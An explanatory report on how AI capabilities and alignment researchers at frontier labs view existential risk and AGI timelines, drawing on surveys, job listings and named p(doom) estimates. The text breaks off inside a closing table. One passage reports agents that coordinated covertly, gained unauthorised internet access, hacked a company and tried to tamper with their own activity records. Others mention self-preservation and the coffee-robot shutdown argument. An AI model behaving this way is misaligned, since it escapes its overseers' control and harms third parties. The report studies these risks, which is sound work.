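# How AI capabilities researchers view existential risk and timelines, and how their views affect alignment work

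## Who capabilities researchers are and what they disagree about

Capabilities researchers are the scientists and engineers who make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more. They design the systems, train them with growing amounts of data and computing power, and look for methods that improve performance on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), testing for dangerous abilities, and protecting against misuse.

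Both kinds of researcher work at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) lists five: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People inside these companies disagree about how soon AI will match humans, how dangerous that would be, and what they should personally do about it. Most AI researchers work elsewhere, in universities and ordinary firms, and their opinions are a poor guide to what lab staff think.

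### How a frontier lab divides its technical work

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is built in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing and code. In post-training, researchers turn it into a usable assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Infrastructure teams maintain the data, chips and software that both stages depend on. The labs' job advertisements describe these roles in some detail, but companies write them to attract applicants, and many are undated.

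Pretraining engineers spend much of the week fixing problems. Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* includes tracing faults through hardware, networks and the training process, building dashboards to monitor runs, and running experiments to shorten each training step. Anthropic wants people who would happily split their time about evenly between research and engineering. During a launch, the team works long days and answers calls on evenings and weekends. The role in *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, also at Anthropic, involves more research. Sample projects include comparing the computing efficiency of different versions of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Anthropic also hires infrastructure engineers to process the training data, for example by removing duplicates and splitting text into the fragments that a model reads.

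Reinforcement learning staff build environments for models to practise in. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes* describes a team that simulates long tasks with interruptions and ambiguous instructions, then writes evaluations to measure whether the model's abilities have improved. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* describes a team that prepares pretrained models for release in ChatGPT and other products.

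Much alignment work consists of trying to break things. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes typical projects that include training a language model to defeat the company's own safety techniques and seeing how far it gets. Interpretability researchers reverse-engineer the computations a network learned. Every member of Anthropic's interpretability team writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results, according to its *Research Scientist, Interpretability*. Evaluators measure what models can do and how they behave. OpenAI's Preparedness team monitors and predicts dangerous capabilities, according to *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. Another OpenAI team works on the safety of agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a long series of actions. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, its members examine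 real failures and turn them into tests and training data.

Researchers' working weeks have changed quickly. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how they spent their time. They described forming hypotheses as quick and coding and debugging as slow, even for senior people. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers mostly directed and reviewed its work. One employee had not written any code for about five months. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a summary of the figures by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August,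 which means that it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised.

Alignment researchers also delegate work to AI. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Choosing problems and judging results are the parts of the job that humans still control most, in both capabilities and alignment research.

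Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). That share understates the effort because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, a point that IT之家 attributes to the company. Headcounts depend on where one draws the boundaries of safety work. In 2024, a member of the team at Google DeepMind said that any number between 30 and 50 was a defensible count of the people working on its two main safety themes.

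Capabilities and alignment researchers are hard to tell apart because their job titles differ more sharply than their work does. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* advertises a role in a group named "RL Capabilities", but the person hired is to advance both alignment and capabilities. The safety lead in OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* puts new methods into the company's core model training. Anthropic's interpretability researchers run a joint project with the pretraining team. Advertised salaries don't consistently favor either kind of work. Anthropic offered more for its reinforcement learning job ($500,000 to $850,000) than for its alignment job ($350,000 to $500,000), while OpenAI offered more for agent safety ($380,000 to $500,000) than for reasoning research ($295,000 to $445,000).

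In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capabilities work precisely enough for a law or voluntary agreement to limit the compute spent on making AI more capable. They concluded that the edges are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and chose to err towards counting doubtful work as capabilities. The research group Epoch AI had a similar difficulty classifying tasks within capabilities work. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks frontier research into more than sixty tasks, but does not sort them by stage of training because jobs such as writing experiment code recur at every stage.

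### The alignment problem and instrumental convergence

Most of the worry about advanced AI rests on two arguments, and a researcher's view of the danger often depends mainly on what they think of those arguments.

The alignment problem arises because developers cannot write down everything they want. They train a system on something they can measure, and the system may score well without doing what they intended. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would track progress round the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without ever finishing the race. Anyone watching could see the fault. The concern is about systems whose work people can no longer easily check, or which behave well in training and differently afterwards.

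Instrumental convergence is the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek self-preservation and resources, because these are useful for nearly any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without any fear of death. If the argument is right, a badly specified goal might be harder to fix than an ordinary bug, because a capable enough system would have reasons to resist correction. Existential risk refers to the most extreme possible outcomes, which are human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

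Real incidents provide some evidence on this but don't settle it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information, and attempted to tamper with the records of their own activity. Gaining extra access during an assigned task fits the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts, though one incident cannot establish a general tendency. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, however, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that their team at Google DeepMind traced a model's apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions.

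### How alignment became a separate specialism

Worry about existential risk from AI predates the AI industry. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that thinking machines might sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. In the mid-1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described what he called an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would build a still better successor. He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea at length. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet answered that diminishing returns would slow any such process. For decades the debate took place mostly outside AI laboratories.

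That changed when people who took the danger seriously founded companies to build the technology. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. In an interview the following year, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December, Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit.

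In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave alignment its first research programme that a machine learning engineer would recognise. It recast worries about AI as practical questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. By 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams, and the two published a training method together. A person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the system. The method later became a standard part of post-training, so this early success in alignment research also made commercial chatbots possible.

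DeepMind later formed an Alignment team and a Scalable Alignment team, which Google DeepMind names as the predecessors of its current safety group. Some of the first alignment researchers had also done some of the most consequential capabilities research of the period. Several OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's list of its staff's earlier work includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the human-preferences method, as well as GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, and the scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with more data and computing power.

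### Four questions that people run together

Researchers' views on AI risk involve at least four separate questions, and a researcher's answer to one does not determine their answers to the rest. People arguing about AI risk tend to combine these questions by classing each researcher as a believer or a sceptic.

Capabilities researchers disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Studies define AGI in different ways, but here it means AI at or above human level across most cognitive work. A person's timeline is their estimate of the arrival date. It is a forecast about technology, so someone can expect AGI within three years and look forward to it.

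Whether researchers think advanced AI could be catastrophic depends on their views of the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, and on what they think people might do with such systems. Researchers who agree about a danger can still disagree about when it will arrive. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group disagreed widely about when it would happen. The sample is too small and self-selected to estimate percentages for the profession. The interviewers approached 182 people, and only seven of the 25 they interviewed worked at a frontier lab at the time.

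Researchers who accept the danger may still doubt that alignment research would help, and their timelines affect which approaches look worthwhile. Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to prefer conceptual approaches that might scale to superhuman systems. It avoided day-to-day problems with Gemini, Google's main model, because it considered them poor analogies for future risks. The team has since reversed that policy. Its members now think that present models probably resemble the systems that will speed up AI research, and they want to be ready if timelines turn out to be short.

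Whether a particular researcher should work on safety depends partly on skill, temperament, career and replaceability. A lack of safety experience need not rule anyone out. OpenAI tells applicants for its agent safety role that they do not need any, and it welcomes people who have only recently come to see the field as critical.

Amira and Jonas are invented researchers who train models at the same lab. Both expect AGI within five years, and both put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in ten. Amira thinks that safety methods tested on today's models will mostly carry over to the next ones, and that the alignment team needs her experience with reinforcement learning, so she applies for a transfer. Jonas thinks that a method's success on systems weaker than their supervisors is little evidence that it will work on stronger ones, so he puts his hopes in regulation and stays in pretraining.

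Suppose a new result convinces Jonas that alignment research works after all. He might still stay, because he is good at keeping thousands of chips running and believes others would do the alignment work better. On a questionnaire about only dates and probabilities, Jonas and Amira would have given the same answers throughout.

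## What surveys of AI researchers have found about risk and timelines

Surveys of AI researchers mostly collect estimates of dates and probabilities, and most respondents work outside the frontier labs. Two surveys, each with thousands of respondents, produced opposite headlines, but their results can both be true because they used different questions. In one, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. In the other, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

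### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, she says the 2024 results are coming soon, so the newest figures in the series are from October 2023.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. To keep the survey short, they gave most questions to a random subset of respondents.

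One question, which all respondents received, was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day, then divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

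Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions. The broadest asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second specified that the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI. The third kept the broad wording but added a 100-year limit.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
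|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The answers also cover more than extinction, since a respondent who expects humanity to survive under the permanent control of machines, or of a few people who own them, could count that as disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that the data don't show how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents' written comments suggest it may be a small part.

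In the table, the group asked about a catastrophe from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than the group asked about a catastrophe from AI of any kind. These answers are logically inconsistent, because the second category includes the first. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The 5% figure is therefore too sensitive to wording to measure the risk, but it is a rough sign that researchers take the possibility seriously.

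About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Optimists made up more than half of everyone who gave 5% or more. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

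Support for safety research grew between 2016 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports that 49% of respondents wanted society to give it higher priority in 2016, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that a strong majority thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it had. That survey went to authors from two top conferences in autumn 2019, and 524 of 3,030 (17%) responded.

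Answers favoring safety research are weaker support for alignment research than they look, because Grace's team defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, with examples from interpretability to policy. The team also asked about the alignment problem specifically, using Stuart Russell's description, which warns that an advanced system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems, so a researcher could accept the whole argument for alignment and still see no reason to switch to working on it.

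When asked in 2023 which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of researchers chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have moved towards caution, but the two results don't establish a trend because the 2023 options did not include stopping and the question covered all AI progress, not just frontier development.

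### When researchers expect human-level AI

The AI Impacts forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Each of 1,714 respondents supplied three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. A respondent who thinks such machines will never exist lowers the average at every date, so the few extreme sceptics affect the result. The year 2047 is therefore not quite the date that a typical researcher expects, though news reports often treat it that way.

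The same calculation gave 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The estimate then fell by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, leaves open whether researchers had learned from this progress or were continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 estimate of 24 years fits that habit, but the 2016 estimate was 45 years, so habit alone cannot explain the series.

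The wording of the question affects these dates more than a year of rapid progress did. Half of the respondents gave a year for each fixed probability, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years. The other half gave a probability for each fixed year, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team weights them equally.

The gap is still larger when the question is about jobs instead of tasks. A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast reached 50% in 2116, almost 70 years after the forecast for every task. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. Differences between the questions might have contributed to the gap. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that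 science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. A statement that researchers expect human-level AI "by 2047" therefore depends on a choice of question that could have moved the date by decades.

Forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check against events. In 2023, respondents expected it to be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. Less than three years later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development. Leading supervised tasks is different from writing a good paper alone, but the comparison suggests the 2023 dates for research work were too late.

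The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked 475 people about AGI, but not when they expected it. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Researchers who doubt scaling may still expect AGI soon, either because they think somebody will soon find the missing method or because they think the labs already combine scaling with enough new ideas.

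Most of these surveys question a new group of people each time, so the results can change simply because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it can show when individuals change their minds. A repeated panel is also better suited to a field where opinions from 2023 are already old. Surveying the same people repeatedly doesn't remove any bias in how they were chosen, and those who agree to keep forecasting AI probably follow the subject more closely than most of their colleagues.

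### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, thought that asking researchers to predict the future hid the variety of their opinions. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they took names from papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before publication. Their list included people who build AI, people who apply it in other sciences, and social scientists who study it. They invited 99,516 authors, offered no payment, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

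The researchers surveyed were more positive about AI than the British public. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 British government survey, the figures for the public were 57% and 28%.

The best-known result comes from an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote 3,718 answers, which were sorted by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%.

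No single worry dominated, and the ranking depends partly on how the coders defined the categories. Besides existential risk and alignment, they had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One comment in the safety category said that AGI was approaching and that people were not ready for it. Together, these five categories account for at most 12%, assuming no answer fell into more than one of them. That would be more than malicious use, but merging the categories for misuse would give a larger total. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. She nevertheless sees the low figure as a correction to headlines about extinction, which is fair if the claim being corrected is that most AI researchers are preoccupied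 with the end of humanity.

About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so people may have been agreeing with different statements. Around 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The sceptics more often named hype (10% against 2%). Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

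### Why 5% and 3% do not conflict

A probability estimate is a measure of how likely someone thinks an event is, while their greatest worry is only the concern they rank first. A danger can therefore be serious even if almost no one names it as their greatest worry.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a median probability of about 5% and a mean of about 9% for an extremely bad long-run outcome, and about 38% of them answered 10% or more. A group of 100 researchers would produce similar figures if 42 said 1%, 20 said 5%, 28 said 10% and 10 said 50%. The median would be 5%, because the 50th and 51st lowest answers are both 5%. The mean would be (42 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 28 × 10 + 10 × 50) ÷ 100, or 9.2%.

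Suppose each of the 100 now writes down their greatest worry. Of the ten who gave catastrophe a 50% chance, three write about human extinction, four about losing control of AI, and three about terrorists using AI to make a virus, which a coder would classify as malicious use. The other 90 write about more familiar problems. One of them gave catastrophe a 5% chance but writes about fake election videos, because she has already seen some and is almost certain there will be more. As in the UCL survey, 3% name existential risk and 4% name alignment and control, and these answers are consistent with the probabilities the same people gave.

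Most of the 100 could also say that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance and expects large improvements in medicine may think the balance favourable, though others would consider a 5% risk of extinction too high for any benefit. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits (summarised in O'Donovan and colleagues).

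In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 of the AI researchers it surveyed how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern.

The 5% figure is good evidence against the claim that only a fringe of AI researchers takes catastrophe seriously. The 3% figure is probably a better guide to what researchers would work on if they followed their strongest worry, and few would work on preventing extinction. Neither team asked people about both, so nobody knows how often the same person gives catastrophe a high probability but names something else as their strongest worry.

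### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expect AI to be an existential threat. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and he wanted careful analysis of particular risks and policies instead. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey's questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

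Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though it should cover other topics too. In her FAQ, she adds that people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried, and that even uncertain guesses are enough to disprove this. She argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they admit it.

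Dietterich is right that the question with five outcomes requires people to assume that superhuman machines will exist. A researcher who sees a 50% chance of such machines ever existing, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, should answer 10% to that question, although the overall risk is 5%. But the three direct questions are about future AI advances or advanced AI systems and contain no such assumption, so a sceptic can answer zero. Their medians were 5% or 10%, no lower than the median for the five-outcome question. The assumption therefore cannot have produced the headline figure, although repeated mentions of superhuman machines in a survey may still make them seem more likely.

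Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. If a question doesn't specify a mechanism, one person may be thinking of a rogue system, another of a war and a third of a slow loss of influence, and the median combines all their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for predictions at all. They argue that it treats researchers as having special access to the future, and that a single probability conceals both the researchers' uncertainty and their other concerns. Their own open question avoids this by suggesting no answer, but it allows only one response, so it cannot show how many people consider extinction a serious danger without ranking it first.

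People may also be poor at putting small chances into numbers. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If AI researchers behaved the same way, an answer of 5% might reflect a belief in a very small risk. Grace doubts this because someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and many respondents wrote far more than 5%. She also knows of only one time the effect has appeared. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that 5% means "practically never", but it is less helpful for deciding whether a person who says 5% would say 1% or 10% on another day.

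### Who replies

Most of the people invited to each of these surveys did not respond. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15% in 2023. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. About 5% of those invited completed it, and about 4% were included in the final analysis. Grace uses the 4% figure when she compares the two surveys. She also notes that the UCL team does not seem to have tried to measure nonresponse bias. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

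A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, particularly because the organisation's funders include supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore probably had no special reason to take part. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, while the median among people who had thought about those effects a lot was 9%. The difference might arise because thinking about the problem makes people more worried,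 or because worried people think about it more.

The opposite bias is harder to rule out. People who find the subject silly may close the survey, as Dietterich did for his own reasons. In 2023, 492 people opened it and answered nothing. If all of them had given an extremely bad outcome no chance, adding their answers to the 2,704 real ones would reduce the share who gave 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall to just below 5%. Even this extreme assumption changes the result only slightly. Answers from the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey could change it much more, but their opinions are unknown.

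Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. This partly confirms the suspicion of Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that busy senior people would ignore such emails. But seniority made little difference to opinions. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have had different priorities.

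Industry researchers were the most under-represented group. Their share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey were also more likely to work in academia than non-respondents. The effect on the headline figures seems small, since industry and academic respondents to AI Impacts gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. Karanam likewise found the same share worried about existential risk in both groups in the UCL survey, but researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

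The choice of sample can matter more than any of this. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median risk of 25% and a median date of 2033 for AGI. People who lead safety organisations have usually chosen that career because they think the danger is serious, so the 25% reflects the views of an already concerned community. Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists in the same study. These groups answered different questions in different years, but the gap between 0.38% and 25% is too wide for wording alone to explain.

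### The missing survey of frontier lab staff

No published survey appears to have sampled capabilities researchers at the frontier labs as a group. AI Impacts and Zhang's team contacted people who had published conference papers, the UCL team contacted people who had posted papers on arXiv, and AAAI contacted people connected with a scientific society. Some lab employees will have answered, but the results separate industry from academia at best, and "industry" includes both pretraining engineers at OpenAI and researchers at small medical software firms. Equal medians for academia and industry are therefore weak evidence about views at the labs. Field's survey of 111 experts, the interviews with lab researchers and Gates's 97 interviews with AI researchers explain how people reason, but they can't show how common each opinion is inside a lab.

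A survey that could do so would need a list of staff from the companies themselves. Sampling from published papers would miss the many engineers at the labs who publish nothing. O'Donovan and colleagues also expect commercial secrecy to make researchers' opinions harder to collect. Job titles would not reliably separate capabilities staff from alignment staff, so it would be better to ask people how they had divided their time over the past few months. It would also be better to include alignment staff at the same companies for comparison.

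An independent organisation would have to collect the answers and keep them from employers. Removing names would not be enough, because a manager could recognise the only senior reinforcement learning researcher in a London office from the answers to three demographic questions. The organisation would also have to withhold results for small teams from publication.

The response rate would matter even more than in surveys of the whole field, because people with doubts about their employer might be either the most eager to answer or the most afraid to. Suppose 60% of respondents think the danger is serious. If 15% of staff responded, the true share in the company could be anything from 9% to 94%, depending on what the rest think. If 70% responded, the range would narrow to between 42% and 72%.

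The questions would need to define AGI, set a date by which the catastrophe might happen, and specify whether "catastrophe" means extinction or loss of control. The open question about people's greatest worry should come first, so that the wording of the other questions doesn't suggest an answer. Respondents should also say whether they think alignment research can reduce the risk, and whether they have considered doing it themselves. Without those last two questions, readers of the survey could not tell researchers like Amira and Jonas apart.

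## Why researchers' estimates differ

A researcher's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. People usually state it as a single number, often without a date or an exact definition of the catastrophe. Published figures run from under 1% to 99%, and even researchers with very similar training give very different figures. They may disagree about what kind of thing AI is, the less worried ones may never have heard the arguments for worry, or researchers may adopt the opinions of the people they work with.

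### The range of named estimates

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the lowest and highest estimates below. The others appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Under 1% | Existential catastrophe |
| Evan Hubinger, head of Alignment Science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
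| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | Human extinction |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Up to 20% | Catastrophe from AI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99% | Existential catastrophe |

These people were estimating different things. Amodei's figure is higher than Hubinger's, but it has no deadline and could include disasters that most of humanity survives, so it doesn't show that Amodei is more worried. Axios says that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who means "I can't rule it out" may therefore give the same number as someone who has worked through the argument.

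In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drives to survive and dominate came from evolution, and that machines will lack them unless people build them in. The instrumental convergence argument challenges this directly, because it holds that having any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. Hinton often points out that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Yampolskiy starts from a similar idea but treats it as close to a proof that control is impossible, which is how he reaches his 99% estimate. LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap between their views.

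Hubinger gave his figure while publicly supporting a colleague who had resigned. His reason was that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under human control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. This forecast is conditional, so converting it into a p(doom) would also require knowing how likely Christiano thinks the condition is.

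Researchers who disagree modestly about each step toward catastrophe can reach very different overall estimates, because the overall estimate is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a researcher sees a 90% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, a 40% chance that it then has goals nobody intended, and a 50% chance that people then fail to correct or contain it. The researcher's overall estimate is 18%. A colleague whose answers are 50%, 10% and 10% ends up at 0.5%. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of 36, although they differ by at most a factor of five on any one step.

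Most of these steps are factual claims, and disagreements about existential risk also seem to be mainly factual. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk, traced about 40% of root disagreements over existential risk to people's models of cause and effect, 26% to their forecasts, and 11% to their value judgements.

### Beliefs about what AI is

Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. To find out what divides experts, he used Claude to extract objections from transcripts of 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted, then turned the most common ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree)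 to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. They were also more likely to want AGI soon. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

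| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
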